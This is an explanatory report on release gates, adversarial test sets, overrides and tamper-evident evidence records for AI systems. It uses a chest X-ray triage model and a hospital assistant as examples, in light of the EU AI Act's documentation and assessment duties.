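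1. At least every three months, and before any major release, people outside the development team assemble 200 fresh attempts per class. They use recent research and red-team findings, and keep the attempts secret from the developers.
2. The maker fixes the limits before anyone runs the attempts. The candidate has to meet them on the fresh set, and must not do worse than the current release on the core by more than a stated margin.
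3. The pipeline runs the current release on the fresh set as well. Otherwise a harder set of attacks could look like a decline in the candidate.
4. After the decision, the fresh attempts join the core, and the developers may study them. The next fresh set has to contain new ones.
5. The maker refreshes the suite early if it adds a new defence, gives the assistant access to new data, or learns of a successful attack on the product or a similar one.

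The difference in success rates between the two sets shows how outdated the core set has become. Suppose none of 200 core attempts to obtain patient data succeeds, but 10 of 200 fresh ones do. If both sets were equally hard for the assistant to resist, the chance that all ten successes would fall in the fresh set would be less than one in 1,000. The maker should then stop presenting the core result as evidence of security, block the release if the 5% success rate exceeds the limit for that class, and look for the weakness the ten attacks share.

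## Running the tests in the pipeline and blocking a release

The maker of the X-ray software now has a pass rule, a held-out test set, and tests for changed conditions and attacks. These protect patients only if the pipeline runs the tests on the exact version hospitals will receive and blocks its release if a test fails. A team may unknowingly deploy different files from the ones it tested, or mistake a crashed test for a passed one.

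### One gate run from start to finish

Suppose the developers have retrained the model and submit it as a candidate. A gate run could go as follows.

1. The pipeline fixes the version of everything the result depends on. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, for the model weights, the code that prepares the images, the flagging threshold, the test set and the pass rule.
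2. It runs the cheap tests, which check that the software starts, opens files from both scanners and moves a flagged X-ray to the top of the reading list.
3. It runs the expensive tests on the held-out X-rays, the images from a new hospital, the blurred copies and the attacked images.
4. It applies the pass rule and then blocks the candidate, promotes it or asks for a human decision.
5. A promoted candidate goes to a few hospitals first, in exactly the version that passed. The current release stays installed.
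6. If the candidate behaves as expected, the maker extends it to the other hospitals. Otherwise the pipeline restores the current release.

The first step also applies to software from outside the company. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026) recommends tying each outside component to one fixed version, so that nobody else can change what the pipeline runs. But fixes then no longer arrive automatically, and an update becomes riskier the longer a team puts it off.

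Quick tests run first to save time and to limit use of the held-out X-rays, because developers learn a little about that set from every result on it. A candidate model that cannot open a file from scanner B should fail before it is tested on the held-out set, so the quick tests need their own images.

Stopping at the first failure can hide other faults. If a poor result on scanner B ended the run, the developers might retrain the model for two weeks before learning that it also fails at a new hospital. Sousa and Correia solve this by skipping only the steps that depend on the failed one.

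How often a team can run the whole gate depends on how long it takes. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, measured a median run of about seven minutes for a marketing chatbot, with each additional test adding about six seconds. That was short enough for the chatbot's developers to run the gate every time they merged a change. Certifying 500 X-rays against attack could take about 15 hours, so it makes sense only for a version that the maker intends to release.

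The table shows the decision for the X-ray candidate. The maker writes the first two columns before the run.

| Condition | If the candidate fails | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90%, at 95% confidence | Block | 465 of 500, lower bound 90.8% | Pass |
| At most 2 points below the current release, at 95% confidence | Block | Lower bound −0.8 points | Pass |
| Newly missed collapses at most 3% of those the current release finds | Radiologists decide | 12 of 460 (2.6%) | Pass |
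| Sensitivity under attack of at least 70%, at 95% confidence | Block | 375 of 500, lower bound 71.6% | Pass |
| Scanner B: at most 5 points below the current release, at 95% confidence | Block | Lower bound −9.2 points | Fail |
| New hospital: sensitivity of at least 85%, at 95% confidence | Block | No result, because the test timed out | Fail |
| Clinics where 1% of patients have a collapsed lung: at least one flag in five correct | No release to these clinics | 16% correct | Fail |

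The pipeline blocks the candidate for two reasons, which need different remedies. The maker only has to rerun the timed-out test, but the result on scanner B requires more test images or a better model. If the candidate had failed only the last condition, the maker could have released it to every hospital except those clinics.

#### Releasing to a few hospitals first

A canary release quickly reveals a faulty installation, but it is a weak test of sensitivity. Suppose the first hospitals take 1,000 X-rays in a week and 22 of them show a collapsed lung. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 93% would find about 20 of these and one with 80% about 18, so the maker could hardly tell them apart.

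The share of flagged images is more informative and is available before radiologists write their reports. With 5% false alarms, the candidate should flag about 69 of the 1,000 X-rays. The maker could return to the current release if the share falls outside 5% to 9%, since a working candidate's share would stay within that range almost 99% of the time. A shadow deployment before the canary release would also allow a direct comparison, because both releases would process the same X-rays and radiologists could check those where the results differ.

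Rolling back a release may involve more than restoring the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* treats the whole deployed configuration as the unit of rollback, including the data transformations and search indexes that a model depends on. If the candidate came with a new flagging threshold, restoring only the old model would pair it with that threshold, a combination nobody had tested. Rollback also doesn't correct the faulty version's earlier readings of patients' X-rays, so the restored release should read those images again.

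### Changes that must trigger a run

Many changes can alter what users get and are reasons to run the gate, most obviously new model weights. The table includes changes to the language-model assistant that answers staff questions about the reading list.

| Change | Example | How the pipeline can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or threshold | The developers retrain the X-ray model | A developer submits the change |
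| Prompt | Somebody rewords the assistant's instructions | A developer submits the change |
| Retrieval documents | The hospital updates the guidelines that the assistant searches | The hash of the document index no longer matches the tested one |
| Decoding settings | The assistant gets a higher temperature | The hash of the settings changes |
| Serving software | A new program runs the model at lower numerical precision | The hash of the installed software changes |
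| A supplier's model | The company that hosts the assistant's language model updates it | The supplier announces a new version, or answers to fixed questions change |
| Automated grader | The team switches to a cheaper grading model | The hash of the test configuration changes |
| Place of use | A hospital with a third type of scanner buys the software | The installation form lists an untested scanner |

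Serving software can also change a model's test score. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested a small language model on 889 short programs whose output it had to predict. The model answered none correctly with the serving software's default precision for stored intermediate results, and 12 correctly with a higher precision. The test contained only programs the model had failed before, so a change was more likely to raise the score than lower it. Still, a paired sign test would show 12 wins and no losses as a significant improvement, even though the model's weights were the same in both runs.

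A change of grader can be just as hard to notice. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for chatbots that answer from a client's documents. They compared two language models as graders on 1,200 answers. The cheaper one was barely better than chance at recognising answers that the documents did not support, with an AUC of 0.60 against 0.78 for the other, but its output was always in the right format and its explanations sounded plausible. The gate therefore requires a new comparison with human labels whenever the grading model changes.

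The place of use belongs on the list because an unchanged system can still meet new conditions. The self-driving car company Waymo applies its release criteria before safety-relevant software updates and before it enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

Teams often exempt configuration changes from the checks they apply to software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. InfoQ (2026) reports that faulty settings spread this way across hundreds of data centres and caused widespread failures. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if necessary.

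Most of these changes happen inside the company, so the pipeline can start testing as soon as somebody submits one. But a supplier may update its model without notice. To detect an update, the maker has to send the assistant the same questions on a schedule, and if it does this weekly, a fault could affect users for up to a week before the maker detects it. Using a fixed version of the model is safer where the supplier offers one.

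To save time, a team can run only the tests that a change is likely to affect. But Sousa and Correia point out that two successful runs may then have covered different tests, and that a wrong selection can leave out an essential one. The team can accept this risk during development and run the full set before every release.

### Making a block hold

A gate fails closed if a missing result stops the release. Gates on GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and testing code, do not always fail closed. A job skipped because of a condition reports "Success", even if the team has marked it as required, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. Suppose the test on scanner B depends on another job that prepares the images. If that job crashes, GitHub skips the scanner test, and the skipped test may not block the change. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* recommends setting required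 checks to run even when an earlier job has failed. The X-ray maker could add a final check that always runs and fails if any condition in the pass rule has no result.

A test suite can also report success without running its tests, as Schröder warns. It does this by returning an exit status of zero, the standard signal that a program succeeded. In the software accompanying *The Frontier Must Grow*, a test command that has a list of expected tests now passes only if the report shows that each of them ran and passed.

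Missing cases can raise a score. If 20 of the 500 X-rays failed to load and the candidate would have missed all 20, it would score 465 out of 480, or 96.9%. The gate should check that there are 500 results and count any X-ray without an answer as a missed collapse. Zeloni and colleagues apply the same principle to graders. If a grader returns a score outside the permitted range, their gate sends the case to a person instead of converting the score into a valid one.

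#### Who can change the rule

Developers under pressure to release should not be able to edit the thresholds or write the test result. GitHub lets anyone with write permission to a project set the state of any status check, so a developer could mark a failed test as passed. A team can prevent this by accepting the result only from a specified application. The maker should also store the pass rule where developers can read it but not change it. Only the pipeline should have the credentials to deploy, so that a developer cannot copy a blocked model to the hospital's server by hand.

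A company with three engineers may not be able to separate these roles completely, but it can still require a second person to approve any change to the rule. Sousa and Correia call this the four-eyes principle and note that deadline pressure can turn the approval into a formality.

#### Overrides

Sometimes a blocked release is safer than the version in use. Suppose the current X-ray software has a security flaw that attackers are exploiting, and the corrected version fails the gate only because the test at the new hospital timed out. Sousa and Correia describe a separate fast lane for urgent fixes, to be used very sparingly because the tests it skips might have caught a new fault. Returning to an older version is an alternative only if that version doesn't have the same flaw.

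FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, requires an override to have an appropriate approver, a documented justification and a time limit. The log must show who approved the override and which conditions the release bypassed. For the X-ray software, the head of quality might approve the corrected version for 14 days, citing the missing test as the reason. If the test has not passed by then, the pipeline should withdraw the version or require a new decision, so that the temporary exception does not become permanent.

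Overrides should also be narrow. JFrog's *Waivers*, a guide to a commercial release tool, describes exceptions with an expiry date, a requester and an approver. But if a waiver covers a whole gate, the tool evaluates none of that gate's policies, so the maker would not learn which tests the version fails. A better override lets the tests run, keeps the failed result on record and permits the release despite one named failure. In the United States, the maker cannot use an override to release a candidate that fails a criterion in its authorised change control plan.

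### A gate for models that train on their own work

Schröder specifies a gate for language models that repeatedly train on tasks they generate themselves. A candidate must pass all four of the gate's checks, and a check with no measurement counts as failed.

- **Improvement.** The candidate must beat the current release in a one-sided paired sign test at the 5% level. Each family of related tasks counts once.
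- **Retention.** Accuracy on the held-out tests of each earlier release may fall by at most 0.05, or 5 points.
- **General ability.** Accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks may fall by at most 0.02.
- **Serving.** The software that will serve users has to load the right model and agree with the earlier test answers on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.

The X-ray candidate would fail the first check, because the difference between its 17 newly found collapses and 12 newly missed ones is too small to prove an improvement. Requiring improvement makes sense for a model meant to keep learning, but for the X-ray software it would also block a security fix that left accuracy unchanged.

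A maker has to consider the number of cases when setting a limit, as two of these limits show. On a set of 40 general tasks, one lost answer is 2.5 points, so a limit of 2 points allows no net loss. Schröder has since added a set of 200 questions and an option to count lost answers instead of points. The serving check is too lenient because it has only eight tasks. It can catch a completely wrong model but would usually miss a small change in behaviour. A served model that disagreed with the tested one on 10% of tasks would still pass about 96% of the time.

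The gate never overwrites a release. A label points to the release in use, and the pipeline rolls back a faulty release by moving the label to the release it was trained from. The pipeline also does not install a candidate if another release has replaced the one the candidate was tested against, because the comparison would be out of date.

Schröder's main experiments used a simpler gate that accepted any net gain on 400 development tasks, so they do not show how well the four checks work. In the most successful series, the simpler gate accepted all 12 candidates. Three of the gains on the development tasks were not statistically significant, but all 12 candidates did significantly better than their predecessors on a separate exam. A rule requiring significant gains on the development tasks would have blocked those three improvements. In an earlier series, the simpler gate also accepted all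 12 candidates, but the exam did not confirm two of the gains.

### Checks based on the AI Act

Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code*, whose formula for thresholds combines a declared baseline with a minimum, contains 43 automatic checks based on the AI Act. Fifteen run before deployment and concern data sources and risk management. Another 14 run at the deployment gate and concern robustness and biased outputs. The last 14 concern human oversight and logging while the system is in use. For a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field, the full set of tests before deployment added about 45 minutes to the pipeline, of which robustness tests took 32.

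The chatbot searches 84,000 documents and answers 12,000 questions a day. Its operators rebuilt the document index three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the rate of false answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model's weights had not changed. If users' questions resembled the test questions, the chatbot would give about 850 false answers a day instead of about 380. The quarterly manual audits were too infrequent, and the documentation too static, to stop such a change when it happened. One of the 43 checks compares the index's hash with the hash from the last assessment, and it flagged the first rebuild. This comparison can detect only that the documents have changed, so the gate also needs to run the 500 questions and block the new index if the rate of false answers exceeds a set limit.

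Paul and Nandy compared their checks with a manual audit of the chatbot by legal and engineering experts. The checks reproduced all eight of the audit's findings in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the checks flagged, so most of the saving came from collecting evidence automatically. On a second system, which writes marketing texts, the checks reproduced all four findings.

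This is good evidence that automation can find missing procedures. All eight findings about the chatbot involved something the operators had failed to do or record, such as testing for attacks, logging the temperature setting or reviewing changes to the prompt. The comparison provides less evidence about whether the checks would detect a badly designed test. Paul and Nandy also do not report the number of false alarms, and they studied only two systems.

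The paper's findings depend on its reading of the law, as it acknowledges. For example, it argues that rebuilding the index is not a substantial modification because the weights stay the same. But the Act's definition covers changes to the whole AI system, and a change that doubles the rate of false answers could well affect compliance. A provider therefore can't safely assume it can skip a new assessment whenever the weights are unchanged.

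### Automatic blocks and human decisions

Waymo leaves the release decision to people. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's 12 criteria, which include predicted collision rates compared with those of human drivers, performance in simulated conflicts with other road users, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. An expert responsible for each method reports the results. A committee of senior managers then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation.

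Missing one target seldom decides whether a release is blocked, because no criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have nevertheless blocked or restricted deployments. The board can also approve a release with limits on the roads and weather in which the fleet may drive, how many miles it may drive, and how quickly the new version reaches each city.

This approach suits a product whose most serious failures are rare and take many forms. No single score can combine a predicted collision rate with an unresolved security flaw, and approving a release for limited mileage is often better than fully approving or rejecting it. However, Waymo's paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board holds releases to them. The board can also use its judgement to excuse a bad result that would have led an automatic rule to block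 the release.

Many gates combine the two approaches. Maiorano's gate automatically rejects a version if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and leaves smaller shortfalls for engineers to decide. It promoted 36 of 38 versions and rejected the first two, which cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, against a target of 80%. Ordinary software tests would have let both through. No version had a smaller shortfall, so the study offers no evidence on how well engineers would have decided.

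Such reviews help only if the reviewers are willing to reject a candidate. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a gate that estimates the probability that a candidate is more than 3 points worse than the current release. The stricter of their two settings blocks the candidate if this probability is at least 80% and sends it for review if it is between 40% and 80%. The table compares the results with those of a simple gate that accepts any measured loss of up to 3 points, using 200 test cases.

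| True change in the candidate | Simple gate promotes | Gate with review promotes | Sends to review | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| No change | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

If busy reviewers approved everything they received, 63.8% of the worse candidates would reach users, more than twice as many as with the simple gate. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the pipeline didn't have, such as more test cases or a radiologist's opinion of the newly missed collapses, and without it an unclear result should still block the release.

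The maker of the X-ray software can enforce the minimum sensitivity and the limit for scanner B automatically, so that nobody can accept a known loss to meet a convenient release date. People can decide whether a candidate that meets these limits is good enough and which hospitals should receive it first. They can add restrictions, but removing one requires a formal override.

### From monitoring to the next gate run

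Results from monitoring after release should trigger new gate tests. Paul and Nandy's framework includes monitoring for changes in the outputs, the document index, the prompts and any small add-ons trained for the model, as well as a monthly check for new abilities. Depending on the signal, the system gets an automatic robustness test within four hours, a human risk review within 48 hours, or a full new assessment. The chatbot would answer about 2,000 questions in four hours, so when the operator makes the change itself, it should keep the old version in use until the new one has passed. It should use such deadlines only for problems that it can't discover beforehand.

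After an alarm, the maker also needs new test cases, because rerunning the last gate on an unchanged X-ray release would only give the same result. If a hospital reports several missed collapses, the maker should collect a fresh sample from that hospital and test the current release on it. Maiorano's team similarly turned failures from earlier runs and internal use into new tests, and its largest test set grew from 59 cases to 133.

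A change in the mix of cases can be enough to require action. The current X-ray release does worse on scanner B, so if that scanner's share of the collapses rose above 60%, overall sensitivity would fall below the declared 90%, even if the code and weights had not changed. The maker could schedule a new gate run for when the share reaches 40%, which would leave time to collect images and retrain. If the current release fails that run and no better version is ready, the maker has to restrict its use on scanner B or lower the declared sensitivity until one is.

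## Keeping results as evidence a regulator can check

The gate has blocked the X-ray candidate, and the developers can now collect more images from scanner B or retrain the model. They also have to keep the record of the run long after that work is done. An assessor may read it before the next release, or an authority may ask for it years later because a hospital has missed several collapsed lungs. The people who ran the test may have left the company by then, so the record has to be clear without their explanation.

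### What the AI Act requires the maker to keep

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to check this. Medical-device law also covers the X-ray software, so its provider must draw up a single set of documents with the information that both laws require.

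The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, starting with the system's intended purpose and its version, including how that version relates to earlier ones. The provider must describe its test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics it used for accuracy and robustness. It must also explain why those metrics suit the system and report accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. A dashboard with the latest score would not be enough, because the documentation must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

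Under Article 18, the provider must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Springlex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024), a copy of the provision, lists the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation, the EU declaration of conformity, and any decisions and approved changes from notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products. The Act does not settle whether a new version starts a new ten-year period. Under medical-device law, the period starts when the last device is sold, so the X-ray maker should use that date for these documents too.

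Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while in use, so that providers and users can monitor them and trace problems. A log entry for the X-ray software might show that the current release read an image at 14:07 and did not flag it, but not whether that was correct, because no radiologist had yet read the image. A gate record contains the right answers, but only for the test images. Providers must keep the operating logs for at least six months under Article 19, compared with ten years for the test reports.

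Compliance guides sometimes confuse test logs with the logs a system generates automatically. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes Article 18 as a duty to retain automatically generated logs, but the article's list of documents to keep does not include them. A maker that deleted every file called a "log" after six months would lose test results it needs for another nine and a half years.

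A notified body does not have to take the documents on trust. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives it four powers.

1. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, including remote access with security safeguards.
2. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
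4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters.

The notified body also carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again. The provider must tell the notified body about any intended change to the approved quality management system, so a new test procedure for the gate could need review. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, applies all these rules to AI in medical devices as part of the ordinary product assessment. But it lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties, including those on documentation, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits, so the X-ray maker's exact duties could still change.

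### The record of the blocked candidate

An evidence record for the X-ray candidate could start by identifying everything that affected the result. The hashes below are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate run | No. 212, from 16 November 2026, 18:02 UTC, to 17 November, 05:41 UTC |
| Candidate | Version 4.3; weights 9f2c…71ab; image preparation 03de…c85f; flagging threshold 0.62 |
| Current release | Version 4.2; weights b770…1e49; same image preparation and threshold |
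| Main test set | Version 3, 5a18…e0d3; 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung (400 from scanner A, 100 from scanner B) and 2,000 without |
| Earlier candidates scored on this version | None |
| New-hospital test set | Version 1, c4f1…90b6 |
| Environment | Software image e6b9…247d; test code 1d05…fa38; graphics card and driver versions |
| Pass rule | Version 5, 77ce…3b12; in force since 1 June 2026 |

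The second part gives each condition, the date the maker adopted it in 2026, and the result. All bounds are at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Adopted | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 12 January | 465 of 500; lower bound 90.8% | Pass |
| At most 2 points below version 4.2 | 12 January | +1.0 point; lower bound −0.8 | Pass |
| Newly missed collapses at most 3% | 12 January | 12 of 460 (2.6%) | Pass |
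| Sensitivity under attack of at least 70% | 9 March | 375 of 500; lower bound 71.6% | Pass |
| Scanner B: at most 5 points below version 4.2 | 9 March | 84 of 100, against 88; lower bound −9.2 | Fail |
| New hospital: sensitivity of at least 85% | 1 June | No result; the test timed out | Fail |
| Clinics where 1% have a collapse: one flag in five correct | 1 June | 16%, based on 100 false alarms in 2,000 | Fail |

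The last part would contain the remaining slice results, the decision and the signatures. On scanner A, which has no limit of its own, the candidate found 381 of 400 collapses and the current release found 372. The pipeline blocked version 4.3, nobody requested an override, and version 4.2 stayed in use. The pipeline signed the record at 05:41, and the head of quality signed it later that day.

The adoption dates let an assessor confirm that every threshold was set before the run, as Article 9 requires. The record should also link to a file with both releases' scores for every image. An assessor needs that file to recalculate the bound of −0.8, which depends on the 29 images where the releases disagree.

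The maker should never edit a finished record. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, recommends treating each version of a document as unchangeable so that others can reconstruct past results. If radiologists later correct some of the labels, the maker should add a new record that describes the corrected test set and refers to the old record.

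### Why failed and abandoned runs belong in the file

An assessor can't judge a pass without knowing how many attempts came before it. Suppose a new version of the hospital's language-model assistant has a 30% chance of passing the gate on each run. If the developers run the gate up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is 83%. A file containing only the successful run would look the same as one from a version that passed on the first attempt. Retraining the X-ray model until one version passes by luck has a similar effect.

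Abandoned runs matter because someone may have stopped them when the early results looked bad. To make them visible, the pipeline can number each run and write an opening entry before the first test starts. If run 211 has an opening entry but no result, the maker has to explain why. Developers can still experiment freely on their own tuning data, as long as every run that uses the held-out set goes into the file.

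It is unclear whether the Act requires all of this. Annex IV covers all test reports, but a provider could argue that reports on a blocked candidate do not concern a system it has put on the market. The maker still benefits from keeping them. If the file shows 40 passes and no failures, an assessor cannot tell whether the developers are skilled or the rule is too weak. The scanner B result also documents a weakness that the maker will have to address in its risk management.

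### What hashes, signatures and reruns prove

Suppose that, a year later, an employee changes the candidate's result on scanner B from 84 to 90. The edited record has a different hash, but only someone who knows the original hash would notice. In an append-only log, each entry therefore contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to record 212 would alter every later hash. The maker could still recalculate the whole log, but if it sends the newest hash to the notified body every week, it can rewrite at most the last week's records without detection. The notified body can then check that older records have not changed since the maker sent the hash, but not whether they were true to begin with.

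A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key approved exactly this record. Developers should not have access to the pipeline's key, because they could use it to sign an invented result. The pipeline can also sign a build attestation, a statement of which code and inputs produced which output. A chain of attestations connects the 465 detections to the tested weights, and those weights to the file that hospitals install. But an attestation covers only the inputs declared to the pipeline, and an undeclared input passed every gate that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested.

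Rerunning the test shows whether the recorded model and data produce the recorded result. An assessor that also writes its own scoring program can catch mistakes in the maker's calculations. The X-ray software should find 465 collapses again, although a different graphics card may round numbers differently and change the decision on a borderline image. The maker and the assessor should agree beforehand on how large a difference to accept. The assistant needs a wider tolerance because its answers vary from one run to the next. If 16 of 200 attempts to get forbidden treatment advice succeeded the first time, 13 or 19 successes in a rerun would not be suspicious.

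A rerun also requires the model, the data and suitable hardware, perhaps ten years later. The model may be hard to obtain if it belongs to another company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a hypothetical system that screens job applicants using an outside company's model. They found that the provider of such a system may struggle to get the technical information it needs to prove compliance. The amended AI Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access. The maker of the assistant should use that agreement to secure access to a fixed version of the model, and should store the model's answers in case the supplier withdraws that version anyway.

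#### Proving a score without handing over the model

A hospital has no right to inspect the X-ray model, but it may want proof that the model on sale achieved the declared score, which cryptography can provide. The maker publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the maker from substituting another model later. A program then translates the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

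The main drawback is computing time. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the results of the assistant's 600 attack attempts could take 150 hours. The equations work with whole numbers, so the maker may also have to round the model's weights and then show that the rounded version behaves like the one on sale.

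Hardware-backed proofs are much faster. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, record exactly which program and model they loaded, and sign that record with a key built into the chip. The hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken such defences. This is a serious weakness here because the AI system's maker has physical access to its own computers and a reason to cheat. Running the test at an independent data centre reduces this risk.

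For the X-ray software, a rerun by the notified body is cheaper than either kind of proof and easier to understand. None of these techniques can show that the test was good. If the training data and the test set shared some patients, the hashes would match, the signatures would be valid, and both a rerun and a cryptographic proof would confirm the inflated score.

### Letting an auditor check a secret test set

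To find a fault like this, an auditor has to examine the test data, but the data are useful only as long as the developers cannot see them. The maker can meet both needs by committing to the test set before the first gate run, which means giving the auditor a hash of every image and label with a secret random number mixed into each. The random numbers prevent anyone who has a copy of a particular X-ray and its label from using the hashes to find out whether it was in the test.

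The auditor later chooses 60 of the 500 positive images at random. The maker shows these images in a secure room and reveals their random numbers, and the hashes prove that nobody has replaced an image or changed a label. The auditor's own radiologists then read the images. If 5% of the 500 labels were wrong, a sample of 60 would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. The auditor can also compare patient identifiers with those in the training data, preferably for the whole set, since this requires no radiologists.

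The auditor should then check who has used the test set. The AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Validation data is the Act's term for data that a provider uses to tune a system or its learning process. If the developers have repeatedly adjusted the model to improve its gate results, their "test set" arguably fits the definition of validation data better. A log of who opened the set and which results the developers received helps the auditor decide which definition applies.

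A notified body can also test the system on its own X-rays and keep them secret from the maker. This is a stronger check on the choice of patients, because the maker didn't choose them. The notified body should report only totals to the maker's developers, or they will gradually learn its test set too.

Article 18 requires the maker to keep the documentation for ten years, but its list does not include the test images. A hospital may withdraw its permission to use them, or privacy law may require the maker to delete them. The maker can then no longer repeat the test exactly. It should record the deletion and keep whatever scores it lawfully can, along with any signed report from an auditor who saw the images.

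### From a test result to a claim

A hospital cares more about whether the software will find 90% of collapsed lungs among its own patients than about how it performed on 500 test images. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such a claim to its evidence and sets out each step so that others can challenge it. For the X-ray candidate, the argument would need at least these steps.

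| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software finds at least 90% of collapses in cases like those in the test set | Gate record |
| The test set resembles the patients and scanners at the hospitals that will use the software | Sampling plan and inventory of customers' scanners |
| The labels are correct | Blind second readings by radiologists |
| The test cases did not influence the model | Split by patient and log of access to the test set |
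| Hospitals install the version that the maker tested | Hashes and build attestations |
| Conditions remain similar after release | Monitoring results |

The gate record directly supports only the first step. The second step is the weak one for this candidate, because the candidate's overall sensitivity would fall below 90% if half of the X-rays with a collapse came from scanner B. To write down the second step, the maker has to compare the test set with its customers' equipment.

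The people who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, and they can easily collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. An official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed all 14 people on board, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because many people assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of flying. The X-ray maker should therefore ask someone outside the development team to look for reasons each step might be false, and should record the objections and answers.

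### Continuous auditing

An assurance case can be out of date by the next release. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from the European standards organisation ETSI, describes how to renew the evidence automatically. A company first collects the legal and technical requirements that apply to its system. It then translates them into risks, measurable requirements, metrics and thresholds, and stores these in a machine-readable file. The same file controls the automatic tests and is the source for the documentation that people read, so the documented rules always match those the pipeline applies.

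The assessment runs whenever the company deploys a new model, and at fixed intervals in between. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives a conformity status, which the company or its auditor must revoke or adjust if later results fall short. ETSI also requires the company to justify each threshold by the intended use, specify how long it will keep the evidence, and identify known sources of uncertainty. A company can include a supplier's component by having its software query the supplier's assessment results. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, similar to the one in the X-ray example.

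In one of the specification's examples, a company checks an assistant for customer-support staff every week and at each deployment. At most 0.5% of its outputs and log entries may contain personal data, and the system passes with a measured rate of 0.3%. But the example gives neither the number of outputs nor a confidence bound. If the company had checked 1,000 outputs and found personal data in three, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 0.8%, and the system would fail a rule that required this bound to be no more than 0.5%. It would need nearly 4,000 outputs at the same measured rate to pass. Under the specification, companies should document variability, with confidence intervals as one option, so the example is less strict than it could be.

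The two examples keep their evidence for 180 and 365 days. Those periods may suit monitoring data, but a maker that used them for its gate records would keep those records for far less than ten years.

For the X-ray software, continuous auditing is most useful if hospitals keep supplying new, labelled images, since an unchanged release would always get the same score on the old ones. The method also allows self-assessment, so a system can receive an automatically issued status without an outside check. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment, but acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly require it. ETSI's specification is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity.

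### What compliance tools check

A small company without lawyers may turn to an online compliance checker instead. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Ten covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only four covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and four covered the logging duty in Article 12. Eight of the checkers were questionnaires, and none of those covered Article 15. Two of the four tools that did were chatbots, whose coverage can depend on how the user words the question. Given the same description of a system, one of these chatbots classified it as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when the chatbot ran on GPT-5.

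The other two tools examine technical material. COMPL-AI scores a model on its benchmark results, including those for resistance to cyberattacks. The second scores how well a provider's documentation matches the Act's requirements, so a well-written description of a poor test could score highly. Tao and colleagues found no tool that explicitly checked whether users' answers were complete or consistent. They recommend using the checkers for initial orientation and not as evidence of compliance. Many of the tools aim only to classify a system's risk, so they cover little about testing. The danger is that a company files the resulting report as if it covered everything.

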